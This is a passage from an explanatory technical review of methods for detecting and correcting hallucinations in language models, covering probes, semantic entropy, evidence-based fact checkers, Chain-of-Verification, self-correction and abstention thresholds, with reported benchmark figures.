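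These models are now old, but recent work on small open models suggests that overconfidence has persisted. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters and two OLMo2 models. Before attempting a problem, each model had to choose between solving it and passing it to a stronger system. The researchers then compared this choice with the results of five attempts. The models tended to take on problems they could not solve. On mathematics, the untrained Qwen3 models scored 0.49 to 0.53 on macro F1, which averages performance on the two choices and has a maximum of 1.

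Reinforcement learning that rewarded correct choices raised the self-assessment scores to between 0.75 and 0.80 and left the models about as good at solving problems as before. Fine-tuning directly on the correct choices often destroyed the models' ability to solve the problems. On mathematics, models fine-tuned this way kept only a third of their original performance on average. Sampling came close to the trained models' self-assessment scores without any training. For Qwen3-4B on mathematics, agreement among five answers scored 0.78, compared with 0.80 for the trained model.

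A choice between solving and delegating does not test calibration, because the model never gives a probability, but evidence from token probabilities supports the same conclusion. *Actionable Hallucination Detection* (Vijayvargiya and Lokesh, 2026) examined Qwen3-4B as an agent, a system that carries out tasks by calling software tools. When a user left out a detail such as a travel date, the model sometimes made one up, and it could give the invented value a probability above 80%. It also gave low probabilities to some details that the user had supplied, so the probabilities for invented and supplied values overlapped too much for any threshold to separate them reliably. Both studies used models far smaller than today's leading ones, which may be better or worse calibrated.

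### Reading the model's internal states

Inside the network, each layer represents each token as a long list of numbers, called its hidden state. These numbers may carry information about reliability that does not reach the output probabilities. The standard tool for extracting it is a linear probe, which computes

p = σ(w · h + b),

where h is the hidden state, w and b are weights learned from labelled examples, and σ is a function that converts any number into a probability between 0 and 1. A probe takes almost no computation to run, but what it detects depends on its labels.

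Kadavath and colleagues trained a classifier to predict, from the question alone, the probability that a model knows the answer. They call this probability P(IK), for "I know". They had the model answer each TriviaQA question 30 times and used the share of correct answers as the label. The classifier was an extra output layer, which they trained together with the rest of the network. On new TriviaQA questions, the 52-billion-parameter version was well calibrated, with an AUROC of 0.86. Without further training, it reached 0.93 on arithmetic, but only 0.69 on writing Python functions and 0.61 on LAMBADA, where the task is to complete a story. Its probabilities were often poorly calibrated on these new tasks.

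*Semantic Entropy Probes* does not require correct answers for training. It samples several answers to each of many questions, computes the semantic entropy for each question and labels it high or low. It then trains a linear probe, using logistic regression, to predict that label from a hidden state. The trained probe works without resampling, and one version works before the model has written any of its answer. Like semantic entropy, the probe misses errors that the model repeats in every sample.

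In the tool-calling test, Qwen3-4B usually invented the same plausible value each time, so semantic entropy had an AUROC of only 0.64. The probe trained to predict semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.55. On tasks with unfamiliar tools, both did no better than chance.

EigenScore, from *INSIDE* (2024), uses the model's internal states without training a classifier. It samples several answers, takes a vector from inside the network for each, and measures the vectors' spread as the average logarithm of the eigenvalues of their covariance matrix, with a small constant added to keep the score finite. The score rises when the answers differ in more directions. EigenScore doesn't require sorting answers into groups, but it can miss an error that the model repeats in every answer. *INSIDE* therefore also truncates extreme activations during generation to make the model less likely to repeat the same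 overconfident answer.

Later tests of EigenScore have been less favourable. In *CausalGaze* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026), it had AUROCs of 0.52 to 0.74 on three models with about 7 billion parameters. These figures need some caution, because for one model the results table gives EigenScore, perplexity and semantic entropy the same AUROCs on two different datasets, which may be a copying error.

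### Flagging invented names and dates as they appear

Most of these methods give one score to a short answer. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (Obeso, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) presents probes that score every token of a long response as the model writes it. The probes detect invented entities, such as names, dates and citations, rather than false claims. An entity has a clear start and end in the text, whereas a system can usually extract a claim only after the sentence is complete.

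The training works as follows:

1. A model writes detailed responses to prompts about people, court cases, scientific topics and sources.
2. Claude Sonnet 4, with web search, finds the entities and labels each one as supported, unsupported or lacking enough information. The last two count as hallucinated.
3. Every token takes the label of the entity it belongs to.
4. A linear probe learns to predict these labels from the hidden states of a layer near the end of the network. An entity's score is the highest score of any of its tokens.

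The detector uses the highest score because an error may be confined to one token. For example, only the final digits in "born in 2002" may be wrong. A stronger version of the detector also trains LoRA adapters, small sets of extra weights inserted into the network. The adapters can change what the model writes, so training penalizes departures from its original token probabilities. In a test on an 8-billion-parameter model, this penalty kept the outputs almost unchanged but slightly reduced accuracy.

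On long responses from Llama-3.3-70B, the linear probe had an AUROC of 0.87 and the LoRA version 0.90, compared with 0.71 for a version of semantic entropy adapted to long text. The probes had similar AUROCs, 0.87 and 0.91, on HealthBench, a set of medical prompts they had not seen in training. They also identified wrong solutions to mathematics problems, which contain no entities to check, with AUROCs of 0.86 and 0.88. In an experiment on the smaller Llama model, probes trained only on short answers scored about 0.10 lower on long text than probes trained on long text.

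A probe with an AUROC of 0.90 still makes many mistakes. The LoRA probe caught 72% of invented entities at a threshold that also flagged 10% of genuine ones. In a response with 100 entities, ten of them invented, it would flag about seven invented entities and nine genuine ones, so more than half of its warnings would be false alarms. Obeso and colleagues consider the probes too unreliable for production use.

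The labels are also imperfect. A human checker agreed with 84% of a sample of 50 labels. When the researchers planted errors in paraphrased Wikipedia passages, the labelling system found 81% of the errors and wrongly flagged 16% of the unchanged entities. Checking entities can miss false relationships between real ones, such as the claim that Marie Curie won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 1903.

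### Do probes learn truth or features of the dataset?

A probe can score well without detecting whether answers are true. Suppose a model answers most geography questions correctly and gets most questions about minor actors wrong. A probe that only detects whether a question is about an actor will have a high AUROC on these questions, but it will miss geography errors and flag correct answers about actors. Yao, Feng and Xia (2026) raise a version of this objection in *When Answers Stray from Questions*. Citing earlier work by Levinstein and Herrmann, they argue that signals about factual accuracy become entangled with the context of the question.

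Classifiers that read a model's hidden states can perform worse on kinds of data they weren't trained on. SAPLMA, which reads the hidden states of an answer, had AUROCs of 0.76 to 0.83 on biomedical questions from the BioASQ dataset when its training included such questions. When it was trained only on three general question sets, its AUROCs fell to 0.55 to 0.64. In the tool-calling study, Vijayvargiya and Lokesh found that a linear probe's score on Qwen3-4B dropped from 0.78 to 0.62 on unfamiliar tools.

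Yao and colleagues respond by removing information about the question from the answer's representation. Let h_Q be the hidden state of the question's last token and h_A that of the answer's last token. Their method, question-answer orthogonal decomposition, keeps only

v = h_A − ((h_A · h_Q) / ‖h_Q‖²) h_Q.

This subtracts the part of the answer vector that lies along the question vector. For example, if h_Q = (2, 0) and h_A = (3, 4), the subtracted part is (3, 0), which leaves v = (0, 4). The system does this in several layers, selects the components that best separate correct from incorrect answers in the training data, and passes them to a small neural network. It requires no resampling.

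After training on the general question sets, this detector had AUROCs of 0.72 to 0.78 on BioASQ across four models, 11 to 19 points above the best competing probe for each model. Training on biomedical questions would have added only about two points. A second version, which adds back the question's hidden state, scored higher than the first when the training data included biomedical questions (0.81 to 0.86) but lower when it did not (0.65 to 0.74). Information about the question therefore improves results on familiar topics and harms transfer to new ones, which is consistent with the objection. The method reduces the problem, but the tests cover only short answers, one random seed, and transfer to one new domain.

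Results from the entity probes provide another reply. These probes performed no worse on medical prompts, perhaps because their training data was much more varied. But success on a new topic does not rule out every shortcut. For example, a probe could learn that models invent citations more often than countries, which would also be true in medicine.

Vijayvargiya and Lokesh change the hidden states instead of only reading them. Their Latent Critic is a LoRA adapter that runs alongside an unchanged model as it writes a tool call. A special token at the end of the call then prompts the adapter to report its verdict, for example that the date has no basis in the conversation. Its training examples come from conversations with a simulated user who withholds some details, so the agent must have made up any values it supplies for them. The verdict depends on whether the conversation supports a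 value, so a guessed date counts as a hallucination even if it is right.

On Qwen3-4B, the critic had an AUROC of 0.97, which fell to 0.93 on unfamiliar tools. A separately trained judge of similar size that read only the text had 0.92 and 0.88. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of cases, the critic caught 39% of the invented values and the judge 28%. Good transfer to unfamiliar tools did not hold on a second model, Llama-xLAM-2-8B, where the critic's AUROC fell from 0.93 to 0.65 and the judge's from 0.90 to 0.63.

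Even a probe that transfers well may not be measuring a model's knowledge of its own limits. Kadavath and colleagues note that P(IK) could be learning how hard a question is in general. To test this, they compared two models of similar ability with different training data. Each was somewhat better at predicting its own success than the other's, which is evidence of some self-knowledge, but the effect of training on a model's own results was small. The entity probes seem to rely even less on self-knowledge. When Obeso and colleagues used a probe built on one model to check text from another, the AUROC was typically within 0.02 to 0.04 of its value on the first model's own text. The probe had no access to the internal states of the model that wrote the text, so it could not have been measuring that model's internal uncertainty. A probe on an open model can therefore check text from a closed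 commercial one, with one extra pass over the text.

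## What does checking claims against sources add?

An evidence check compares each claim with text from outside the model, unlike resampling and internal probes. Pesaranghader and Li give the example of a model that puts the Bank of Canada's policy rate at 4.25% when the latest figure is 5.00%. Checking the claim against an up-to-date page exposes the error even if the model repeats it in every sample.

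Checking a claim against sources works only if the sources do not contain the same mistake. If a model picked up a popular misconception from the web, a web search may return pages that repeat it.

### From a claim to a verdict

An evidence-based checker retrieves passages that may bear on a claim, compares the claim with them, and returns a verdict. The passages can come from a document the user supplied, a fixed collection such as Wikipedia, or a web search. An entailment model or a larger language model makes the comparison. The fullest version has three possible verdicts: the evidence supports the claim, contradicts it, or does neither ("not found").

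Many checkers merge the last two. Tang, Laban and Durrett (2024), in *MiniCheck*, trained a checker that returns only "supported" or "unsupported", because contradictions were rare in their test data. For a claim c and documents D₁ to D_k, the verdict is

verdict(c) = max over j of M(D_j, c),

where M is 1 if the checker judges that the document supports the claim and 0 if not. One supporting document is enough, even if another contradicts the claim. SAFE, the Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator that Wei and colleagues published in 2024, has a different set of three. *Confirmation bias* (2025), a study of AI oversight that adapted SAFE, lists them as supported, unsupported and irrelevant.

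A biography of the actor Lanny Flaherty shows how a claim moves through such a system. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, use it to illustrate the weaknesses of earlier checkers. Suppose the claim is "The film was directed by Taylor Hackford". Their own checker, BAFE, would handle it like this:

1. It compares the claim with Flaherty's Wikipedia page, which does not support it.
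2. A language model rewrites the claim so that it makes sense alone: "The Devil's Advocate was directed by Taylor Hackford".
3. The system runs one Google search for the rewritten claim.
4. A language model compares the claim with the results. If they include the film's own Wikipedia page, which names Hackford as director, the verdict is "supported".

A checker that stopped after the first step would reject a true claim.

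### Small models that compare a claim with a text

An entailment model takes the source passage as its premise and the claim as its hypothesis, and the probability of entailment can serve as the claim's score. In *How Far Can You Get Without a GPU?*, Faujdar and Kadvani (2026) ran a model with 184 million parameters on an ordinary laptop processor, where it checked about four texts per second. They tested it on HaluEval, a benchmark whose false answers ChatGPT was prompted to write. The AUROC was 0.80 for answers to questions, 0.71 for dialogue and only 0.57 for summaries.

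Much of the detector's failure on summaries came from reading only 800 characters of each source, when the median source had 3,458. When Faujdar and Kadvani split the sources into chunks and compared every summary sentence with every chunk, the AUROC rose to 0.68, but this required about twenty times as many calls to the model.

Sentences that combine several facts are harder to check. In an example from Tang and colleagues, a summary of an interview reports that airlines blame weather and labour problems, and that experts disagree. In the interview, the expert accepts the weather excuse and rejects only the labour one. Three of the four claims in the sentence are right, and a checker has to read several lines of the interview together to find the wrong one.

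Tang and colleagues built training data to address this difficulty. They split a claim into facts and had GPT-4 write two sentences for each fact that support it only when combined. GPT-4 then wrote one document containing all the sentences and others that each left one out. The full document supports the claim and the others usually do not, so a model trained on them has to check every fact. For a second set of examples, they started from real documents and removed sentences one at a time. The two sets totaled 14,000 examples, and they added 21,000 more from an existing entailment dataset.

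The best of the resulting models, with 770 million parameters, had a balanced accuracy of 74.7% on LLM-AggreFact, a collection of ten datasets with human labels. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of supported claims that a checker accepts and the share of unsupported claims that it rejects, so guessing gives 50%. GPT-4 reached 75.3%, and the best earlier specialised checker reached 70.4%.

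MiniCheck's main advantage was its low price. Checking the test set of about 13,000 claims cost $0.24 with MiniCheck and $107 with GPT-4. A FActScore biography needs 130 to 205 checks if the system compares each fact with five documents. At the same rates, checking one biography would cost less than half a cent with MiniCheck and between $1.07 and $1.69 with GPT-4.

Those results are from 2024, and stronger language models have since changed the comparison. *Verifying the Verifiers* (Seo, Han and colleagues, 2025) tested a later MiniCheck with 7 billion parameters against 12 general models. MiniCheck had a macro F1 of 81.2%, compared with 88.7% for OpenAI's o1 when given nine worked examples. The gap was widest on claims that require several steps of reasoning. On CoverBench, which includes questions about financial tables, MiniCheck scored 59.3% and o1 scored 75.1%. Adding synthetic multi-step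 examples to another small checker's training data raised its CoverBench score from 58.5% to 66.0%.

Seo and colleagues also found that 117 of their 1,749 test examples had the wrong label and 159 were ambiguous. In one ambiguous case, the annotator may not have known that the "Red Devils" are Manchester United. After the corrections, MiniCheck fell from second place to fifth among nine models. The correction procedure may favour large models, because Seo and colleagues searched for errors only where at least one of four large models disagreed with the human label.

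By November 2026, much larger checkers led LLM-AggreFact. Hobbs and Hinson (2026) report in *GauntletScore* that the best published system was nimble-v4-max, a model with 27 billion parameters that answers closed questions with probabilities instead of writing text. It averaged 79.5%, and their own product, which combines three models, matched it. The benchmark has gained an eleventh dataset since 2024, which makes the lead over MiniCheck look larger. On the original ten, nimble-v4-max averages 78.4%, less than four points above MiniCheck. Both score about 60% on ExpertQA, which consists of answers to questions written by specialists. Some of the remaining errors may be due to wrong labels.

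### Judges that search the web

MiniCheck needs someone to supply the documents, while SAFE finds its own through Google Search. SAFE splits a response into facts, rewrites each one to stand alone and drops those that are irrelevant to the prompt. For each remaining fact, a language model writes a search query and reads the results. It does this five times by default, then judges whether the results support the fact.

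Zhao and colleagues compared SAFE with the FActScore checker and BAFE on 786 facts from biographies. Three annotators with full internet access labelled each fact, and the majority decided its label.

| Checker | Evidence for each fact | Agreement with annotators | Cost per response | Minutes per response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | one Wikipedia page | 70.0% | $0.02 | 0.7 |
| SAFE | five Google searches | 84.5% | $0.49 | 28.7 |
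| BAFE | one Wikipedia page, then one Google search if needed | 89.3% | $0.07 | 7.2 |

Zhao and colleagues attribute FActScore's low agreement mainly to its reliance on one page. Beyond a point, more searching did not help, because SAFE's five queries often returned duplicates and the extra text could distract the judge. The times are for a system that handles facts one at a time, so running checks in parallel would shorten them.

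These percentages are hard to interpret without knowing how many of the facts were true. BAFE counted 90% to 95% of the facts in GPT-4o's biographies as supported. On text that accurate, a checker that approved everything would agree with the annotators at least 90% of the time.

Later systems mostly try to make searching cheaper. In *FIRE* (Xie, Xing and colleagues, 2024), the judge either answers or searches again after each step. With GPT-4o-mini, FIRE checked 559 claims for $0.34, compared with $3.36 for SAFE, and was similarly accurate. Part of the saving came from skipping the search altogether, which the judge did for most claims in one dataset. Skipping the search loses some of the benefit of outside evidence, because a judge that relies on its training can make the same mistake as the generator. Of 135 errors Xie and colleagues examined, 16 came from false information the judge had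 learned in training.

*VeriFastScore* (2025) replaces the separate steps with one call to a model that extracts and verifies all the claims together. The researchers trained the model on the output of VeriScore, a slower pipeline similar to SAFE that skips unverifiable statements.

In *ElementCheck*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) leave simple sentences whole. Their system draws a graph of each sentence, with entities as points and the stated connections between them as lines. If the graph is compact and in one piece, a language model checks the whole sentence against ten search snippets. Otherwise, the model checks each connection separately, and one contradicted connection is enough to refute the sentence. If some connections lack evidence, the system writes new claims about those parts and searches again. Wang and colleagues report that their system had the best average result among the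 methods they compared, across five underlying language models.

### Missing pages, namesakes and wrong sources

A judge that interprets evidence perfectly will still give wrong verdicts if the evidence is flawed. Xie and colleagues traced 30 of their 135 errors to external evidence that was missing, incomplete or inaccurate.

The page needed to check the Flaherty claim was missing, but the evidence existed elsewhere. The problem is worse when no such page exists, as may be the case for a little-known person. A true statement about a local politician's first job and an invented one will both be marked "not found", and more searching helps only if someone has published the fact.

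A page about a different person with the same name can lead a checker to approve a false claim or reject a true one. In an invented example, a model writes that the chemist Anna Weber was born in Linz, although she was born in Graz. The search returns a page about a cellist called Anna Weber, who was born in Linz, so the checker approves the false claim. If the model had written Graz, the checker would have rejected the true claim. In both cases, the checker compares the claim with the page correctly, but the page is about the wrong person. Rewriting the claim to mention "the chemist Anna Weber" helps if the checker also confirms that the page is about a chemist. Xie and colleagues do not count mistaken identity as a separate type of error, so their analysis does not show how common it is.

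Checking a claim against a source can give the wrong result if the source is wrong. FIRE retrieved a page that gave the number of mammal species in the Amazon as more than 430, when the correct number was 427. A checker relying on that page would approve the false figure and reject the true one. Sources can also conflict, and ElementCheck treats conflicts it cannot resolve as a lack of evidence.

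Retrieving more documents makes it less likely that the relevant page is missing, but it also gives a false claim more chances to pass, because MiniCheck accepts a claim if any one document seems to support it. If each document has a 5% chance of seeming to support a false claim, and these errors are independent, the chance that at least one of five documents does so is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%.

### When the generator already has the documents

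Many systems use retrieval-augmented generation, which retrieves documents and puts them in the prompt before the model answers. This makes the right information available, but does not guarantee that the model will use it. The model can still add details from its training that the documents lack, or combine two passages into a statement that neither supports.

Recent models still hallucinate when summarising documents they are given. Hobbs and Hinson cite an October 2026 leaderboard from the company Vectara, which tests models on this task. The latest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI had hallucination rates between 6.5% and 19.2%. The rate for Google's Gemini 4 Argon was 12.1%, compared with 7.0% for the older Gemini 2.5 Pro.

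A separate check can catch these additions, and checking against the same documents requires no new search. But that check will miss any error the model copied from them, such as the article's wrong date for the Moon landing. Catching that error requires a second source.

### Counting "not found" as "false"

With a perfect checker, a system that deletes every unsupported claim would keep only claims that the retrieved text supports. Some of those claims could still be false, because the text may be wrong, and some of the deleted claims could be true. Real checkers also make mistakes, accepting some unsupported claims and rejecting some supported ones.

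For each dataset, Hobbs and Hinson report the share of supported claims that GauntletScore accepts and the share of unsupported claims it rejects. We can use these rates to work out what would remain after filtering. One of the datasets, RAGTruth, contains text that models wrote from supplied documents.

| Dataset | Unsupported claims before filtering | Supported claims lost | Unsupported claims after filtering |
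|---|---|---|---|
| RAGTruth | 7.8% | 15% | 0.9% |
| ExpertQA | 19.7% | 40% | 14.1% |

On RAGTruth, the filter would remove most of the unsupported claims while deleting a moderate share of the supported ones. On ExpertQA, it would delete two in five supported claims and still leave one unsupported claim in seven. Even on RAGTruth, about two-thirds of the deleted claims would have had support in the documents, because supported claims outnumber unsupported ones there by about twelve to one. On ExpertQA, that share would be nearly three-quarters.

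## What can be done with a claim once it is flagged?

Once a detector has flagged a claim, a system can delete it, rewrite it or withhold the whole response. In the invented five-claim biography, a threshold of 3 flags the false claim C and the true claim D but misses E, which is also false.

| Action | What the reader gets | True claims | False claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete C and D | A, B, E | 2 | 1 |
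| Correct C and leave D alone | A, B, corrected C, D, E | 4 | 1 |
| Replace C with another error and make D false | A, B, new C, altered D, E | 2 | 3 |
| Decline to answer | nothing | 0 | 0 |

Rewriting can add correct information, which filtering cannot, but it can also add new errors. Neither method removes or corrects claim E, because the detector never flagged it. Declining to answer removes E and all the other claims.

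### Deleting claims and joining up the rest

The simplest filter uses a threshold that the developer picks by hand, perhaps after reading some filtered responses. This gives no bound on the errors that remain. A threshold that works well on biographies of film stars may let through many more errors on minor politicians, and the method would not reveal the difference.

Jiang and colleagues build filtering into a procedure they call uncertainty-aware decoding. The system pools the claims from five answers to the same prompt, filters them by score, and uses a language model to write the remaining claims up as a paragraph. The best version uses closeness centrality as the score.

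The developer can choose the threshold by hand or, as Jiang and colleagues did, set it at a percentile computed on training data. They note that this second approach can provide a guarantee, citing earlier work on conformal filtering, but their own tests measure average precision rather than how often a response is free of errors.

Pooling claims from five answers lets the final text include true details missing from the first answer, but not details missing from all five. In tests on GPT-3.5 biographies of 180 people, pooling worked better for producing longer texts, while filtering a single answer reached a higher peak precision. The filtered text was up to 18% more factual than an ordinary response with the same number of claims. At 95% precision, closeness scores kept 70% more true claims than the best alternative.

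The last step, merging, can introduce errors after filtering. In the earlier Marie Curie example, a good filter should keep the claims that she won a chemistry prize and that she won a prize in 1903, but a merging model could combine them into the false statement that she won the chemistry prize in 1903. The model might also add an unsupported connection to make the paragraph flow. Given "She moved to Paris in 1921" and "She married a sculptor", it could write that she moved to Paris to marry a sculptor.

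In their merging prompt, Jiang and colleagues told the model to include all the facts where possible, misrepresent none and avoid filler, but they did not explicitly forbid adding information. They scored the finished text but did not report merging errors separately, so their results do not show how common such errors are. A cautious developer could present the surviving claims as a list, or split the merged paragraph again and check that the surviving claims support each part. The second option takes more computation, and the checker can make mistakes too.

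### Chain-of-Verification

Chain-of-Verification, which Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models*, uses one model to find errors and rewrite the text. It has four steps:

1. The model drafts a response. Asked for politicians born in New York City, for example, it includes Hillary Clinton.
2. It writes questions that would test the draft, such as "Where was Hillary Clinton born?"
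3. It answers the questions. Here the answer is Chicago.
4. It writes a final response that takes the answers into account, and leaves her out.

In the basic "joint" version, the model writes and answers the questions in a single prompt that also contains the draft, so it may repeat the draft's mistakes. The "factored" version answers each question in a separate prompt without the draft. "Factor and revise" adds another prompt for each question, in which the model compares the new answer with the draft before the final rewrite.

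Dhuliawala and colleagues tested these versions on biographies by Llama 65B, an open model from 2023, and estimated the FActScore with an automatic checker. Multiplying the score by the average number of facts roughly indicates what each version removed.

| Version | FActScore | Facts per biography | Supported facts (approx.) | Unsupported facts (approx.) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original draft | 55.9% | 16.6 | 9.3 | 7.3 |
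| Joint | 60.8% | 12.8 | 7.8 | 5.0 |
| Factored | 63.7% | 11.7 | 7.5 | 4.2 |
| Factor and revise | 71.4% | 12.3 | 8.8 | 3.5 |

The best version removed about half of the unsupported facts and only about one in twenty of the supported ones. On lists of people by profession and birthplace, a larger share of the correct content was lost. The two-step version, which answers all the questions in one prompt without the draft, cut the average number of wrong names from 2.95 to 0.68, but it also cut the average number of right names from 0.59 to 0.38.

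Rewriting also added correct answers. On questions with several answers, the factored version raised recall from 0.38 to 0.46 and precision from 0.40 to 0.50. Deleting flagged claims could have raised precision but not recall.

Chain-of-Verification works because models often answer a narrow question better than a broad one. Only about 17% of the names in Llama's lists were correct, yet it answered about 70% of the verification questions correctly. Open questions worked better than yes-or-no questions, partly because models tend to agree with a fact stated in the question. But if the model has learned the wrong birthplace for someone, it will probably give the same answer when asked directly. Chain-of-Verification also did worse than filtering in the GPT-3.5 test by Jiang and colleagues, where every version of their filter offered a better balance between precision and number of claims.

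### Rewriting to match a source

Gao, Dai and colleagues (2022), in *RARR*, use web pages to correct text from any model. The name stands for Retrofit Attribution using Research and Revision, and the system works as follows:

1. A language model writes questions that cover the facts in the passage.
2. For each question, the system retrieves five pages through Google Search and selects the most relevant four-sentence extract.
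3. A language model works out how the passage and the extract would each answer the question, and judges whether they agree.
4. If they disagree, a language model edits the passage to match the extract. The system rejects very large edits.
5. The system attaches up to five extracts to the finished passage as evidence.

In one example from the system's prompts, a passage says that airflow switches between a sleeper's nostrils about every 45 minutes. The extract gives an average of two hours, so the edit changes only that figure.

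Gao and colleagues measured attribution, the average share of sentences that the attached evidence fully supports, and preservation, which for an original text x and a revision y is

preservation(x, y) = intent × max(1 − edit distance(x, y) / length(x), 0).

Intent is 1 if annotators judge that the revision fully keeps the purpose of the original, and 0 otherwise. Edit distance is the number of single-character changes needed to turn the original into the revision. Without this second measure, an editor could get perfect attribution by replacing the passage with a copy of a web page.

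The table gives the results for factual questions answered by PaLM, a Google model. EFEC is an earlier editor trained on Wikipedia passages, and LaMDA is a Google dialogue model that revises its responses after a search. LaMDA starts from a lower figure because it collects its own evidence.

| Editor | Attribution before | Attribution after | Preservation |
|---|---|---|---|
| EFEC | 35.4% | 48.3% | 10.4% |
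| LaMDA | 18.3% | 30.4% | 21.1% |
| RARR | 35.4% | 43.4% | 83.1% |

EFEC had the highest attribution, but it often cut a passage down to one sentence. RARR kept most of the text but left more than half of the sentences without full support, partly because it tends to keep claims for which it finds no evidence. A filter that treats "not found" as "false" would delete them. Keeping these claims preserves true but obscure details, along with inventions that no web page discusses.

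Revising a claim to match retrieved evidence can also make a true claim false. A passage correctly said that the series *In the Heat of the Night* aired on NBC from 1988. RARR found a page inviting people to watch it on MeTV, a channel that shows reruns, and changed NBC to MeTV. In another passage, RARR correctly changed the number of Homer Simpson's fingers from five to four but left a conclusion that depended on the old number. Logical dependence between claims is also a problem for filters.

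The wording of the search also affects which evidence it returns. One passage included the claim that California produces the most peaches of any US state. A search for that sentence returned an article supporting it, but a search for "Which state produces the most peaches?" returned a newer article with South Carolina in first place.

### Correcting from memory

Searching takes time and money, so it would be convenient if a model could correct flagged claims without it. Sawczyn and colleagues tested this by having GPT-4o correct the GPT-3 biographies. GPT-4o received only the original prompt and text in one condition, also received a list of sentences flagged by SelfCheckGPT in another, and received a list of individual facts flagged by FactSelfCheck in a third.

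| Information given to GPT-4o | Factual sentences | Non-factual sentences | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| No flags | 23% | 74% | 4% |
| Flagged sentences | 25% | 70% | 5% |
| Flagged facts | 31% | 64% | 5% |

More precise flags helped, but nearly two-thirds of the sentences were still wrong after correction. GPT-4o also judged the corrections, using the Wikipedia biographies as a reference, and the researchers chose the flagging thresholds on the same data. They did not compare the corrected text with the original. Human annotators had found no inaccuracies in 27% of the original sentences, so correction may have helped only a little, although the human and GPT-4o labels are not directly comparable.

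More recent studies cover newer models, but they test short answers instead of long text. In *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, Zhang (2026) asked 29 open-weight models to reconsider their answers without new evidence. Revision lowered accuracy in 20 of 28 tests on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, and in 10 of 28 tests on mathematical word problems.

These losses depend on how many answers were right to begin with. The harm rate is the share of correct answers that revision makes wrong, and the recovery rate is the share of wrong answers that it corrects. The change in accuracy is

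Δ = (1 − initial accuracy) × recovery rate − initial accuracy × harm rate.

When revising its answers on BoolQ, Llama-3.1-70B corrected 35.0% of its wrong answers and changed 5.4% of its right answers to wrong ones. Because 89% of its answers were right at the start, it corrected 122 answers but made 159 wrong, and accuracy fell by about one point. At those rates, revision lowers accuracy whenever initial accuracy exceeds 0.35 / (0.35 + 0.054), or about 87%. Stronger models may also make errors that are harder to correct. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), a case study of six leading models, cites a finding by Li that weaker models correct their own errors at a higher rate than stronger ones.

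The formula also explains why a detector can help. If a system revises only flagged claims, true claims should make up a smaller share of what it revises than of the full text. Zhang tested a similar idea with a classifier that uses signals from the first answer to decide whether to revise it. For Qwen2.5-7B on BoolQ, revising every answer lowered accuracy from 80.8% to 72.3%, while selective revision raised it to 86.0%. He treats the results as exploratory because the surviving records do not establish that all the test data were independent of the data used to tune the classifier. In another test, the classifier missed a gain of nearly 28 points that revising every answer would have brought.

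*When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) reports better results for self-correction, with average gains on every benchmark tested. The gains were largest on logic puzzles in which a model can check a proposed solution against explicit rules. On these puzzles, revision removed about 66% of the errors on average and made at most 2.1% of all answers newly wrong. On a test of expert knowledge, Gemini 2.5 Pro corrected 10.6% of all answers but made 9.3% newly wrong, a net gain of 1.3 percentage points. A claim about someone's birthplace is more like the expert-knowledge test, since the model has no rule to check it against. Chain-of-Verification's results on biographies still show that self-correction can work, though they come from a weak model that had many errors to correct.

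### Declining to answer

A system can abstain when its confidence in an answer falls below a fixed cut-off. In an invented example, a model would get 80 of 100 questions right if it answered them all.

| Confidence cut-off | Right answers | Wrong answers | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 80 | 20 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 75 | 10 | 15 |
| 0.9 | 52 | 3 | 45 |

The first cut-off avoids ten wrong answers at the cost of five right ones. Raising it to 0.9 avoids seven more and costs another 23 right answers. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how bad a wrong answer is. If a right answer is worth 1 point, a refusal 0 and a wrong answer −c, then answering with probability p of being right is worthwhile when

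p − c(1 − p) > 0, or p > c / (1 + c).

If errors and right answers carry equal weight, as in the AA-Omniscience index, the best confidence cut-off for answering is 0.5. If an error is nine times as bad as a right answer is good, the best cut-off is 0.9. These values assume that confidence is calibrated. A cut-off chosen by hand does not bound the error rate, but statistical abstention methods can.

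Hintsanen (2026), in *Hallucination as Output-Boundary Misclassification*, tested a fixed cut-off that combines three signals: agreement among three samples (A), stability when the question is rephrased (P), and the share of the answer's content words that appear in the supplied text (C). The system abstains if

S = 1 − (A + P + C) / 3

is greater than 0.55. She compared this gate with an instruction to abstain when the evidence is insufficient, using 50 questions, of which only ten were answerable. Hallucination here means answering when the model should have abstained.

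| GPT-4o setting | Hallucination, all questions | Answerable questions refused |
|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 30% | 0% |
| Fixed cut-off | 18% | 0% |
| Instruction to abstain | 0% | 10% |
| Both | 0% | 10% |

The 10% represents a single question. The cut-off failed mainly on questions where two supplied sources contradicted each other, letting through 70% of the answers. GPT-4o tended to pick one source and repeat its answer consistently, which kept S low. The instruction worked better on those questions, but it depends on the model following it. In a separate test with no supplied text, GPT-3.5 ignored the instruction on 38 of 100 questions, while the cut-off blocked every answer. This result is partly due to the formula, because C is 0 without a text, and A and P must then add up to at least 1.35 for an answer to pass. The test also counted every answer as a hallucination, even a correct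 one, so it shows that the gate can block answers but not that it blocks the right ones.

A larger test found that small open models often answer questions that have no answer or lack the necessary information. *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared each model's highest raw score for a first word that begins an answer with its highest score for one that begins a refusal, such as "I don't know". Across ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, the answer word scored at least as high as the refusal word on 27% of the unanswerable questions, ranging from 11% for the 9-billion-parameter Qwen 3.5 to 41% for the smallest Gemma 3 model tested. A small classifier trained on the components that most affect this choice raised the share of correct decisions by 12.2 points and reduced wrongful refusals by a factor of 2.5. Better signals can therefore reduce both kinds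 of error, whereas moving a cut-off reduces one but increases the other.

Abstaining works poorly for long text because the system must release or withhold the whole response based on a single score. The five claims in the invented biography have an average score of 3 out of 5, or 0.6. A cut-off of 0.5 would release all five, including both false ones, and a cut-off of 0.7 would withhold all five. If the system used the lowest claim score instead, one doubtful detail could block an otherwise accurate biography.

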